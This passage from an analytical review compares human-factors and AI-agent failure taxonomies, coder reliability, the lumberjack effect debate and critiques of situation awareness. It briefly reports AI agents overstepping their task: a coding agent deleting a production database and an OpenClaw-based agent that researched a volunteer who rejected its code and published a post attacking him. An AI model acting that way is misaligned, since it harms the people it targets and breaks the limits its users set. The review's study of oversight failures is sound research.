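R = (pairs both join + pairs both separate) / all pairs

Six incidents make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The worked example compares the mechanism groups with the agent taxonomy's three stages because both cover all six incidents if we accept the bracketed entry for Asiana.

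- **Mechanisms:** Asiana, Replit and OpenClaw are interaction breakdowns, Deloitte and the chatbots are elementary failures, and Tesla is a systemic failure.
- **Stages:** Asiana, Replit and the chatbots failed "during interaction", Deloitte and OpenClaw "when wrong", and Tesla "over time".

Four pairs of cases share a mechanism: Asiana–Replit, Asiana–OpenClaw, Replit–OpenClaw and Deloitte–chatbots. Four pairs share a stage: Asiana–Replit, Asiana–chatbots, Replit–chatbots and Deloitte–OpenClaw. Only Asiana and Replit share both.

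| | Stages join | Stages separate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms join | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mechanisms separate | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 15 |

The Rand index is (1 + 8) / 15, or 0.60. Both schemes separate most pairs, so they would often agree by chance. Chance agreement is (4/15)² + (11/15)², or about 0.61. This gives a kappa of −0.02, so on these six cases the two schemes agree no more than expected by chance.

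One debatable placement can change this result. If we classify the therapy chatbots as an interaction breakdown, because their design misleads users, and change nothing else, the Rand index rises to 11/15, or 0.73, and the chance-corrected figure rises to 0.41.

The dashes cause a bigger problem because only two incidents, Asiana and Tesla, have an informative category in both reliance and situation awareness. Both schemes group these two together, so their Rand index is 1.0, based on one pair. If we treat the dash as a category of its own, all 15 pairs count and the index falls to 6/15, or 0.40. Neither figure is a good measure of agreement. The first ignores most of the incidents, and the second treats the Deloitte and OpenClaw cases as alike because situation awareness has no category for either.

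The index also requires one category per incident, which discards information. Sheridan marked which of four causes (design, procedure, management and training) applied to each of the 38 events in his review with Nadler, and 29 events had more than one.

Six hand-picked cases can illustrate the method, but they establish nothing general about how much the schemes overlap.

### Synonyms and false friends

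We can also compare definitions and look for a case that fits one category but not the other. Over-reliance and the confidence trap are the closest of three likely matches. Every confidence trap is a case of over-reliance, but the reverse is not true. The Tesla driver over-relied without any conversation, and a chatbot user who accepts a wrong answer despite its many caveats over-relies without falling into a confidence trap.

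In an experiment on reliance, participants state their final answer, but someone reading a chat log usually has to infer from a user's silence that they accepted the AI's answer. If a Deloitte consultant had closed the chat and then discovered in a library catalogue that a reference was fake, the log would have looked the same as if the consultant had accepted it.

Being out of the loop is a condition of the person, while "limited visibility" is a property of what the system shows. The Tesla driver was out of the loop even though he could have seen the trailer through the windscreen and the car had warned him 13 times to pay attention. Limited visibility affected some users of Meta's AI app, who took an active part in their conversations but did not fully realise that the app was publishing them in a public feed. Poor visibility can also put a person out of the loop, as it may have done on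 the Asiana flight. A better display would help the app's users more than the driver, who was not looking.

Some automation surprises are also "boundary violations", but each can occur without the other. After a volunteer rejected its contribution, a coding agent built on OpenClaw looked him up and published a post attacking him. This was both a surprise and a violation, since the agent's task was to contribute code. The Asiana autopilot's climb was a surprise but arguably not a violation, because controlling altitude was its job. A machine can also surprise people by doing nothing, as the autothrottle did when the speed fell, but it has to do too much to commit a boundary violation. A violation is not a surprise if the user has come to expect it, for example because the agent has overstepped twice before.

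Two of the modes described by Wang and colleagues are better candidates for true synonyms. They use "limited visibility" for a lack of observability and "insufficient control" for a lack of directability, both properties that Klein and colleagues wanted in automated teammates. The definitions are so close that it is hard to construct a case that fits one term but not its counterpart. The agent researchers seem to have rediscovered a distinction that cockpit researchers already had, which is some evidence that it is useful.

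### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Incident databases use another family of taxonomies. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some classify why an incident occurred and others classify what harm it caused. The AI Incident Database hosts several of both kinds, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Coding every record under two schemes would directly measure how much the two overlap.

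Two of the hosted taxonomies come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from AI. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The "human-computer interaction" domain covers overreliance and loss of human agency, so it is the obvious place to look for the failures compared here.

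It holds very few incidents. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database had MIT labels for 988 incidents and listed the five largest domains:

| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |

These add up to 948 incidents. If each incident has one domain, the remaining 40 fall under either human-computer interaction or socioeconomic and environmental harms, so human-computer interaction accounts for at most 40 incidents, or 4 percent.

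Wang and colleagues found many more interaction failures in much the same records. Before screening, 309 of their 950 candidates came from the AI Incident Database. If screening removed the same share from each source, about 226 of these remained, or 15 percent of the database's 1,505 records. Most of them probably belong to other MIT domains. Under MIT's definitions, Deloitte's report is false or misleading information, and the OpenClaw deletion could be a lack of capability or robustness. Each incident gets only one domain, so a coder who chooses the harm or the technical fault cannot also record the interaction. The count for MIT's interaction domain would therefore greatly understate how common oversight failures are.

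The causal taxonomy has the opposite problem because it labels 958 of the 988 incidents, or 97 percent, as post-deployment. That label covers nearly every incident but distinguishes very few pairs of incidents.

The repository's names can also be misleading. In it, "misuse" means deliberate, malicious use, which is not what Parasuraman and Riley mean by the term. Its subdomain "Overreliance and unsafe use" includes people who treat an AI as human or depend on it emotionally, which is closer to "unhealthy dependency" than to accepting wrong output. A search for "overreliance" would therefore return cases of emotional attachment to a chatbot as well as cases where someone failed to check an AI's work.

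### Can coders agree on an incident?

If coders of one scheme can't agree with each other, we can't expect them to agree with coders of another. Much of the evidence on coder agreement comes from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which investigators use to sort the human causes of accidents into 19 categories in four tiers: unsafe acts, preconditions for them, supervision, and organisational influences.

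In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 trained coders classify 95 causes from real accident reports. She measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of coders. Alpha was 0.79 for the tiers and 0.67 for the categories. Nine of the 19 categories fell below the usual minimum of about 0.67, including "skill-based error" (0.56) and "decision error" (0.46).

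The coders agreed much better on whether a supervisor had failed to correct a known problem (0.82) than on what kind of mistake an operator had made. When some of them repeated the exercise two weeks later, even their agreement with their own earlier answers on decision errors was only 0.57. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) gave the coders causes already extracted from the reports, so the figures may also be optimistic for accident investigation, where investigators have to find the causes first. Ergai and colleagues nonetheless concluded that HFACS was reliable, but saw room for better training.

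Reviewers of the wider literature disagree about whether HFACS is reliable. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and reported that most had found acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that they had misrepresented three of those papers. He counted only six that had specifically examined agreement between coders, and said five of them had found HFACS unreliable. For this reason, the Air Force had stopped using the military version for its less serious ground accidents in October 2015.

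Burnham's best point is that overall agreement can mislead. The military version adds 147 detailed codes, called nanocodes, most of which obviously do not apply to a given accident. If two investigators choose five codes each and have none in common, they still agree on the 137 codes that neither chose, or 93 percent of the total. The uncorrected Rand index has the same weakness, because it counts every pair that both schemes separate as agreement.

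Shappell replied that nanocodes are local additions, not part of HFACS, and that the Air Force should have cut their number instead of abandoning the framework. That answers much of the criticism of the military version. But *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* also found low consensus at the category level, both among air traffic controllers and among human factors specialists. Ergai's results suggest that the four tiers are fairly reliable but that many of the categories need to be applied with care.

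*The activated failures of human-automation interactions on the flight deck* analysed 257 aviation reports and found that breakdowns in automation were associated with four HFACS preconditions, including the "technological environment" and poor crew resource management (how a crew communicates and shares its work). This is a useful crosswalk between schemes because it rests on cases as well as definitions. The paper also found that problems with crew resource management made skill-based errors 12.7 times more likely and decision errors 3.6 times more likely. Since Ergai's coders applied both error categories unreliably, I would not read much into the gap between the two figures.

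Studies of AI incidents report better agreement, but usually under easier conditions. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of an AI service into four causes, and a check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. The engineers had only four categories and had refined the rules after a pilot round. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a second expert matched the author's labels on all 20 sampled incidents. The paper calls this strong evidence that its six classes are unambiguous, but with only 20 incidents, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The second expert also marked several cases as borderline.

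Wang and colleagues report kappas for the six modes in the table ranging from 0.80 for "failure goes undetected" to 0.93 for "unclear agent role". The second is probably easier to code because a bot's claim to be a therapist is on the record, while coding an undetected failure requires working out who could have noticed the error and when. These coders had also devised the modes, so comparing their figures with those of Ergai's 125 outsiders would exaggerate the difference between the taxonomies.

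The quality of the incident records also matters. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope. Most of the incidents concerned security, but 342 came from the AIAAIC Repository and read like news stories. According to the study, its counts for the harm categories, which depend on those 342 incidents, are measured less reliably. Much of the agent taxonomy's evidence comes from the same repository. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of incident databases for misclassification, because submitters and reviewers bring their own biases.

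### A study to settle the overlap

To find out how much the schemes overlap, researchers would need incidents that nobody had chosen with a particular scheme in mind. Public databases alone would not be enough, partly because they define incidents differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes near-harm, while the OECD's monitor separately records events that could plausibly lead to harm as "hazards". Researchers could draw random samples from confidential aviation reports, chat logs and coding-agent logs, including sessions where nobody complained. They would also need a rule for counting repeated failures. For example, the therapy chatbots could count as one incident or as one for every user they misled.

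Every coder would need the same file of evidence on each incident. Coders who had not helped design the schemes would each apply only one, so that labels from one scheme could not influence their choices in another. They could assign several categories to an incident or record that none was informative.

A study comparing the schemes would most need a second, independent team of coders for each one. Suppose two schemes were identical except for their names, and coders applied them about as consistently as Ergai's coders applied the HFACS categories. Agreement between the schemes would then be only about 0.67, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they made different distinctions. Agreement between two teams using the same scheme shows how much to expect when two labels mean the same thing. If the coders for "over-reliance" agreed with the coders for "perception error" as well as they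 agreed with the other over-reliance team, one of the labels would be redundant, but if they agreed much less, the labels would be distinct.

The sample would have to be large because some categories are rare. "Limited visibility" applied to 38 of 695 incidents, so collecting 50 examples at that rate would take about 900 incidents. Having two teams apply each of the six schemes to them would require roughly 11,000 codings. Starting with reliance and situation awareness alone would require about 3,600.

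## Does more automation predict worse failures?

The lumberjack effect is the clearest test of whether any of these taxonomies can forecast failures, since coders could agree perfectly on every category and still be unable to do so. The effect is the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens, a co-author of the four-stage model, took the name from the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

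Experimenters can test this claim by varying the degree of automation, which rises with higher levels and later stages. If the claim is right, routine performance should rise as automation increases, while workload, situation awareness and performance after a failure should all fall. For example, a more automated surgical navigation system should make the surgeon faster and more accurate and leave them with less to do. But the surgeon is also more likely to fall out of the loop, so an error should do more harm.

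### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and once by results. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Suppose an experiment has three conditions: manual, low automation and high automation. These make three pairs. A pair is concordant if the more automated condition has the better result and discordant if it has the worse one. Without ties,

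τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

| Performance, best first | Concordant | Discordant | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low, manual | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Low, high, manual | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Manual, low, high | 0 | 3 | −1.00 |
| High, then low and manual tied | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |

The last row corrects for ties by dividing by the square root of the product of the number of all pairs and the number of untied pairs, which gives 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each measure and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

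| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but Onnasch and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that the results "fairly conclusively" confirm it. The p value they report for workload seems to be wrong, since the 12 taus they list give a one-tailed p of about 0.11.

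A one-tailed test also counts only effects in the predicted direction, which halves the p value. That is defensible here because the prediction came before the analysis. But with two-tailed tests, only routine performance would remain significant at the 5 percent level, and performance after a failure would have a p of about 0.06. Of the nine taus behind the result for performance after a failure, five were negative, three were at or near zero, and one was positive. The evidence is strongest for the prediction that more automation improves routine performance, which is the least surprising one because few people would install automation that didn't help when it worked.

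Ranks also don't show the size of an effect. A large drop in performance counts the same as a barely significant one, and an experiment too small to detect a real drop counts as a zero. The average of −0.34 measures how consistently performance fell, so a designer can't use it to estimate how much worse a failure would be.

In this analysis, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. If the automation kept running but gave bad advice, the errors people made by following that advice counted as lost awareness instead. The result for performance after a failure therefore does not cover a coding agent that keeps working but runs the wrong command.

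### From analysis to action

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for conditions that made the effect stronger. Six of the experiments compared automation that helped people analyse a situation with automation that helped them choose or carry out an action. In these experiments, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that people understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it. If this is right, a hospital takes a bigger risk when its system starts recommending treatments than when it starts offering diagnoses.

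This would be very useful to designers if it held up, but the −0.90 comes from only two experiments. The other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had worked on both of the experiments that did. The team also proposed the boundary after examining several other possible explanations, including participants' experience, the number of tasks and the quality of the display. The boundary is a good hypothesis for a new experiment, but designers should not treat it as established.

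In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation low enough to be free of risk. This is evidence against the hope that a medium degree gives the benefits without the drawbacks. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery is very important.

Even a real lumberjack effect would not always favour less automation. Suppose more automation gains G each time it works and loses an extra L each time it fails, and it fails in a share p of cases. It is worthwhile on average if

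(1 − p)G > pL

If automation fails once in 1,000 cases, the extra loss from that failure has to be more than 999 times the gain from each routine case to make automating a bad choice. Losing a production database could easily be that large a loss compared with the few minutes an agent saves on a routine command, but misfiling an email would not be.

### The nuclear simulator

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the four experiments that used other people and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. These four are weak evidence for or against the effect, because only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure. It found no significant difference. Another, with only three participants per condition, found no significant difference in routine performance. Endsley replied that several of these null results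 were in the direction the effect predicts and came from samples too small to detect it.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a test with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews of three worked by hand and with three degrees of automation in a system that guides operators through written procedures.

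Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak, then occurred, during which the stuck valve could cause a rapid loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again.

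More automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or how quickly or well they responded. Their awareness rose with automation, although the lumberjack model predicted it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human-machine systems".

The awareness result is less certain than it looks. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning on their simulator studies, gives a p value of 0.05 for the difference among the four conditions and, in a separate test, 0.01 for a steady upward trend. The degrees of freedom, which reflect how many independent data points a test has, fit 24 separate operators instead of eight crews of three. Crew members who have just worked through the same emergency together are not independent, so the true p value could be higher.

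### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the study in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. In 2024 Endsley rejected one of the objections and endorsed the other four, which started the argument again.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve broke, while the procedure system worked as designed. If a system helps a crew manage faults and does not fail itself, more of it might well improve their response. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve prevented the automation from continuing. Endsley also rejected the objection, agreeing that many real automation failures are like this. Jamieson and Skraaning's taxonomy of failure mechanisms grew out of this dispute. Designers need to know how crews cope with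 broken equipment, but the study can't show what happens when the procedure system itself recommends a wrong step. The lumberjack effect may be stronger in that case.

The awareness measure was a questionnaire that operators filled in after each scenario. They rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and they suspected that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley objected that operators answered it only at the end of each scenario.

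Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no awareness measure is well validated for process control, that freezing a simulation disrupts the work, and that the stuck valve had occupied operators throughout the scenario. They also noted that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. General knowledge is a weak explanation for the result, because the same crews worked under all four conditions and presumably knew the plant equally well in each. But a more automated procedure might have drawn their attention to the right parameters without helping them follow the parameters' values, and the questionnaire could not distinguish this from better awareness.

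The objection about sample size is stronger. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the original study may have had low statistical power, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, but the effects were still far from significant (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). Endsley's criticism did not address the reanalysis. The reanalysis makes a large effect in this simulator less likely, but its power is lower for smaller effects. A confidence interval would be more useful to designers because it would show how large a loss of performance is still consistent with the data. Loft suggested Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for "no effect" directly.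 Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the answer would depend too much on researchers' prior beliefs.

Wickens and colleagues said the study could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures because it had no measure of routine performance. They are right about the trade-off, but a study of failures alone is still useful to a designer who fears worse failures. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed an earlier experiment with automated procedures that measured both routine performance and performance after failures. Routine work became more efficient, and performance after failures did not change significantly. This is not strong support, because the degrees of freedom suggest only six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The slides also describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

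Finally, the operators' ratings were consistent with the lumberjack effect. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with it and more trouble staying in the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight, and so did Loft, who argued that experts can sense when an unexpected event would exceed their capacity. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the ratings could reflect unfamiliar technology, a dislike of automation or the experimenters' influence. The ratings are a good reason to examine the design, but they are not evidence that crews handled the failure worse. Crews who felt further out of the loop also scored higher on awareness, so at least one of the two probably did not measure what it was meant to.

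Endsley also objected that the task became too easy and that after the first stuck valve, crews would have expected another fault, so the later scenarios could not surprise them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of conditions and that many crews still failed to find the block valve solution or were slow to use it. The crews' difficulties answer the objection that the task became too easy, but they don't show that the later faults were surprising, since crews can struggle with a fault they expect. This matters because the lumberjack effect is supposed to be worst when a failure comes without warning.

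She also argued that the effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that don't find it do not refute it. That is right, but supporters then need to specify when the probability rises and by how much. Endsley cited aviation accidents as evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory. These accidents show that experienced crews can lose track of automation, but they don't show that more automation makes this more likely.

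### Signallers and drivers

Another study of professionals, *Impact of Automation* by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, tested six railway signallers who had each worked at a London signal box for at least five years. They directed trains on a simulator by hand, with preset routes, or with a system that chose routes from the timetable. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a busy platform, and the signallers had to route trains around it for another 15. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 9.

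| Automation | Workload before closure | Workload after | Increase | Performance over the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 | 75% |
| Preset routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 82% |
| Routes chosen from the timetable | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 85% |

Workload rose most steeply with the most automation, but remained lower than in the other two conditions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that it rose so steeply because these signallers suddenly had to get involved in routing and take in more information. Across the periods before and after the closure, they sat back and watched the screens for an average of 365 seconds per 15 minutes, compared with 22 seconds when working by hand.

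This supports the prediction about routine performance and suggests a possible drawback when conditions change. It does not test the prediction about failures. The simulator gave one score for the whole session, so performance after the closure can't be separated out. The timetable system also did not fail, though signallers can't rely on it to choose well during disruption. Balfe and colleagues did not measure awareness because they had no validated way to measure it in rail signalling.

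Research on driving has concentrated on what happens before a failure. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of how partial automation affects drivers' workload, where they look, and whether they take up other activities. Earlier studies had disagreed about, for example, whether drivers looked away from the road much more. Looking away more often could plausibly lead to worse failures, but a driver who does so may still take over in time, so these measures cannot replace a test of the takeover. Comparing partial automation with manual driving also shows the effect of having any automation at all, and gives little evidence about whether each further increase makes failures worse.

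### The effect in AI agents

A commentary, *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), notes that generative AI automates all four stages at once, from gathering information to acting. It says that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators working in narrow domains, and that whether the effect applies to generative AI is an open empirical question.

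The description of the participants overstates their experience, since most were students who had practised an experimental task, but the main point stands. An engine monitor does one job, while the same coding agent might fix a typo and then move a database. Its users may not know what a failure would look like in either task. The effect could therefore be stronger than in the older experiments. It could also be weaker, because users may be able to stop the agent and consult a colleague, which a pilot near the ground cannot do.

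A direct test of whether more automation predicts worse failures has to vary the degree of automation, make the agent fail and measure the recovery. Studies of how closely developers watch their agents, or how well they remember the resulting code, provide only indirect evidence.

### An experiment to settle the dispute

Professional developers would be good participants, since they do complex work and are much easier to recruit than licensed nuclear crews. Researchers could randomly assign them to one of three versions of the same coding agent:

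- one that diagnoses a problem and leaves the developer to choose a fix;
- one that recommends a fix and leaves the developer to carry it out;
- one that chooses a fix, carries it out and reports afterwards.

Comparing automated diagnosis with automated recommendation would test the proposed boundary between analysis and action. Comparing automated recommendation with automated execution would test whether more automation makes recovery even worse.

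Each developer should work with the agent for several hours and encounter only one failure, because a second would not be a surprise. One air traffic control simulation with 192 participants used a single failure. For half of the developers, the agent would make a mistake, such as misdiagnosing a bug, and for the other half, something the agent depends on would fail, such as a state file that is out of date. This split would address the dispute over what counts as a failure in the nuclear study.

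The researchers would measure how quickly and accurately developers did routine work, then how long they took to notice the failure and how much of the damage they repaired. The initial damage should be the same in all three versions, or the most automated agent might look worse just because it had deleted more. Questions about the current state of the project would test developers' awareness but might alert them to the problem, so a separate group should answer them.

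Three versions and two kinds of failure make six groups. With about 70 developers in each, the experiment would need about 420, plus those who answered the awareness questions. A comparison of two groups would then have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. If there were no true difference, it would have about the same chance of showing that any difference was smaller than that. Finding 420 nuclear crews would be impossible, but several training centres could pool their data on the two conditions that differed most among developers.

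If recovery got worse with each step up in automation after both kinds of failure, the lumberjack effect would have held for professionals doing realistic work. If it got worse only when the agent itself was wrong, Wickens and colleagues would have been right that the nuclear study tested the wrong kind of failure. If recovery differed little in any comparison, a company could not expect a less automated agent alone to help developers recover better.

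## Do trust and situation awareness predict failure or rename it?

In the nuclear simulator, the crews who felt further out of the loop scored higher on situation awareness. These two measures of roughly the same state of mind conflict, which raises the question of whether that state explains anything. Some human factors researchers think "complacency" and "loss of awareness" rename failures without explaining them.

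### The charge

A folk model explains behaviour through everyday ideas about the mind, as when someone says a driver crashed because he got careless. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors is prone to such models and use complacency about automation as their main example. They make three complaints.

The first is that a folk model replaces one label with another, when it should break a large concept into parts that someone can measure. A researcher might break down "complacency" by recording how often an operator looks at each gauge and comparing this with how often a careful operator would need to look. Saying that the operator was complacent because he had lost awareness gives the researcher nothing more to record.

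Their second complaint is that no evidence can count against a folk model. An operator who misses a fault is called complacent and one who catches it is not, so either outcome fits the model. The third is that people easily extend folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. This partly follows from the second, because nothing stops people from applying a label more widely if no observation can contradict it.

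Dekker and Hollnagel also point out that a model determines what researchers measure, because it defines which parts of a performance are essential. They propose that the field focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

### The circle

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats an exchange by John Flach that shows the circular reasoning. You lost awareness because you were complacent, and we know you were complacent because you lost awareness.

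Accident reports can contain the same circular reasoning. At Lexington, Kentucky, an airliner took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died. According to Dekker, the investigators used both complacency and lost awareness to explain why. The second explanation is circular if the only evidence that the crew had lost awareness of where they were is that they used the wrong runway. They probably didn't know where they were, but in that case saying so adds no fact to the account of the accident and can't help anyone forecast the next one. The explanation would not be circular if there were separate evidence, such as a recorded remark before takeoff that placed the aircraft on the other runway.

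Dekker considers "loss of situation awareness" a hindsight judgement, meaning only that we now know more than the people involved did then. He reports that 85 percent of the Australian air safety agency's reports in 1996 referred to it. Although a report can mention the term without finding it to be the cause, a label that fits nearly every accident does little to distinguish one from another.

Dekker is most concerned about the courts. In a cross-examination he invents, a doctor agrees that good care depends on accurate situation awareness, then admits not knowing that a combination of drugs had caused the patient problems 18 years earlier in another state. The lawyer could find this fact by working backwards from the patient's death, but beforehand it was one of countless things the doctor did not know. Dekker also describes a real prosecution in which the Crown argued that an operator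 had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people.

These cases support the complaint about over-generalisation, because a research term has become a legal duty. They do not show that the concept is empty, since a prosecutor could also misuse a valid measurement.

### The replies

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that all three are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through people's behaviour, physiology and self-reports. Experimenters can also check awareness against a "ground truth", such as the aircraft's altitude in a simulator. A pilot who states the altitude correctly may still crash, so awareness measured this way is not just another name for the outcome, and a predicted link between the two could turn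 out to be false.

They also defended the concepts as useful for diagnosis. Two operators might get the same poor performance score, one because she has too much to do and the other because he is watching the wrong display. The score alone would not show that the first needs fewer tasks and the second a better display.

The reply is convincing about tests taken before the outcome, but its appeal to the large number of studies on these concepts is less convincing. Researchers who use a model in which awareness is essential will collect awareness scores, and having many scores does not show that another measure would have predicted the outcome less well.

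Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model in 2015 and concluded that they rested on misunderstandings. She treats the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic, as she does the lumberjack effect, so her theory is similarly hard to refute until its supporters say how strong the link should be.

Another reply to Dekker, *Broken components versus broken systems*, concedes that he would be right if awareness were what he describes, but argues that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment, and that systems rather than people lose it. This view fits Grigorev's case quite well, since the old state file held the information he lacked, which an investigator could establish from the files alone. But if the only evidence were the deleted database, "the system lost awareness" would be as circular as the older phrase.

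### Uses that escape the circle

Whether a statement is circular depends on the evidence for the label, not on the label itself:

| Statement | Evidence for the label | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The crew used the wrong runway because they had lost awareness | They used the wrong runway | Circular |
| The operator missed the fault because he was complacent | He missed the fault | Circular |
| The user over-relied on the AI | The AI was wrong and the user accepted its answer | A description, which explains nothing further |
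| Pilots who misstate their altitude recover more slowly from a later failure | Answers given before the failure | Testable |
| Users who approve commands without opening them miss more errors | Logs from before the error | Testable |

Some findings hold even if the label attached to them is circular. In the flight simulation, people monitoring engines missed more malfunctions when the automation's reliability stayed constant. The experimenters set the reliability in advance, so a designer could use this result without mentioning complacency. To show that complacency was the reason, the experimenters would also need to know where people were looking.

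Dekker criticises a study which found that lost awareness caused more incidents when the captain was flying than when the first officer was. But an airline knows before takeoff who will be flying. If incidents are more common with the captain at the controls, that helps the airline forecast them, whatever it calls the cause.

### How well awareness predicts performance

Endsley's review of situation awareness measures reported an average correlation with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT, which pauses the task to ask questions, and 0.41 for SPAM, which asks them while the task continues. These figures are less impressive than they look, because Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that the averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so.

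The median study had 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on a one-tailed test, and about 0.27 to be nearly significant. If an average includes only significant or nearly significant results from studies of this size, it cannot fall below about 0.27, even if awareness and performance are unrelated.

The review also gave each paper a score for whether awareness predicted performance, with full marks for a single significant result. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41 percent chance of getting a significant result. The median paper reported three correlations for each awareness measure. If these are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

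1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 0.79

A paper that reported more correlations would be even more likely to get full marks, although awareness would predict performance no better.

Endsley said she left out the other results because not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is true, since knowing how much fuel is left will not make a landing smoother. But she could have decided which pairs were relevant before looking at the results. By selecting them by statistical significance instead, she removed the evidence that could have counted against the theory, which is what Dekker and Hollnagel complained about.

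When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the average fell to 0.29. Even that may be too high, because 14 papers gave no figures for another 139 results that were not significant.

A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) covered 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual effect was −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that awareness predicts performance only weakly on average, and that improving it may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, calls the association with task performance moderate. The two may not disagree by much, since 0.26 is close to what psychologists usually call a medium correlation.

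Unreliable tests could make situation awareness seem less closely related to performance than it is. If an awareness test has a reliability of 0.5 and the performance measure has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.41 will appear as 0.26. This would be a good defence of awareness as an explanation, but it would not help someone forecast failures, because they have only the unreliable score to work with.

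A correlation of this size can still be useful. Suppose 100 developers each supervise an agent that makes one serious mistake, and 20 of them miss it. They took an awareness test beforehand, which divides them into two halves:

| | Missed the mistake | Caught it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher awareness | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Lower awareness | 15 | 35 | 50 |

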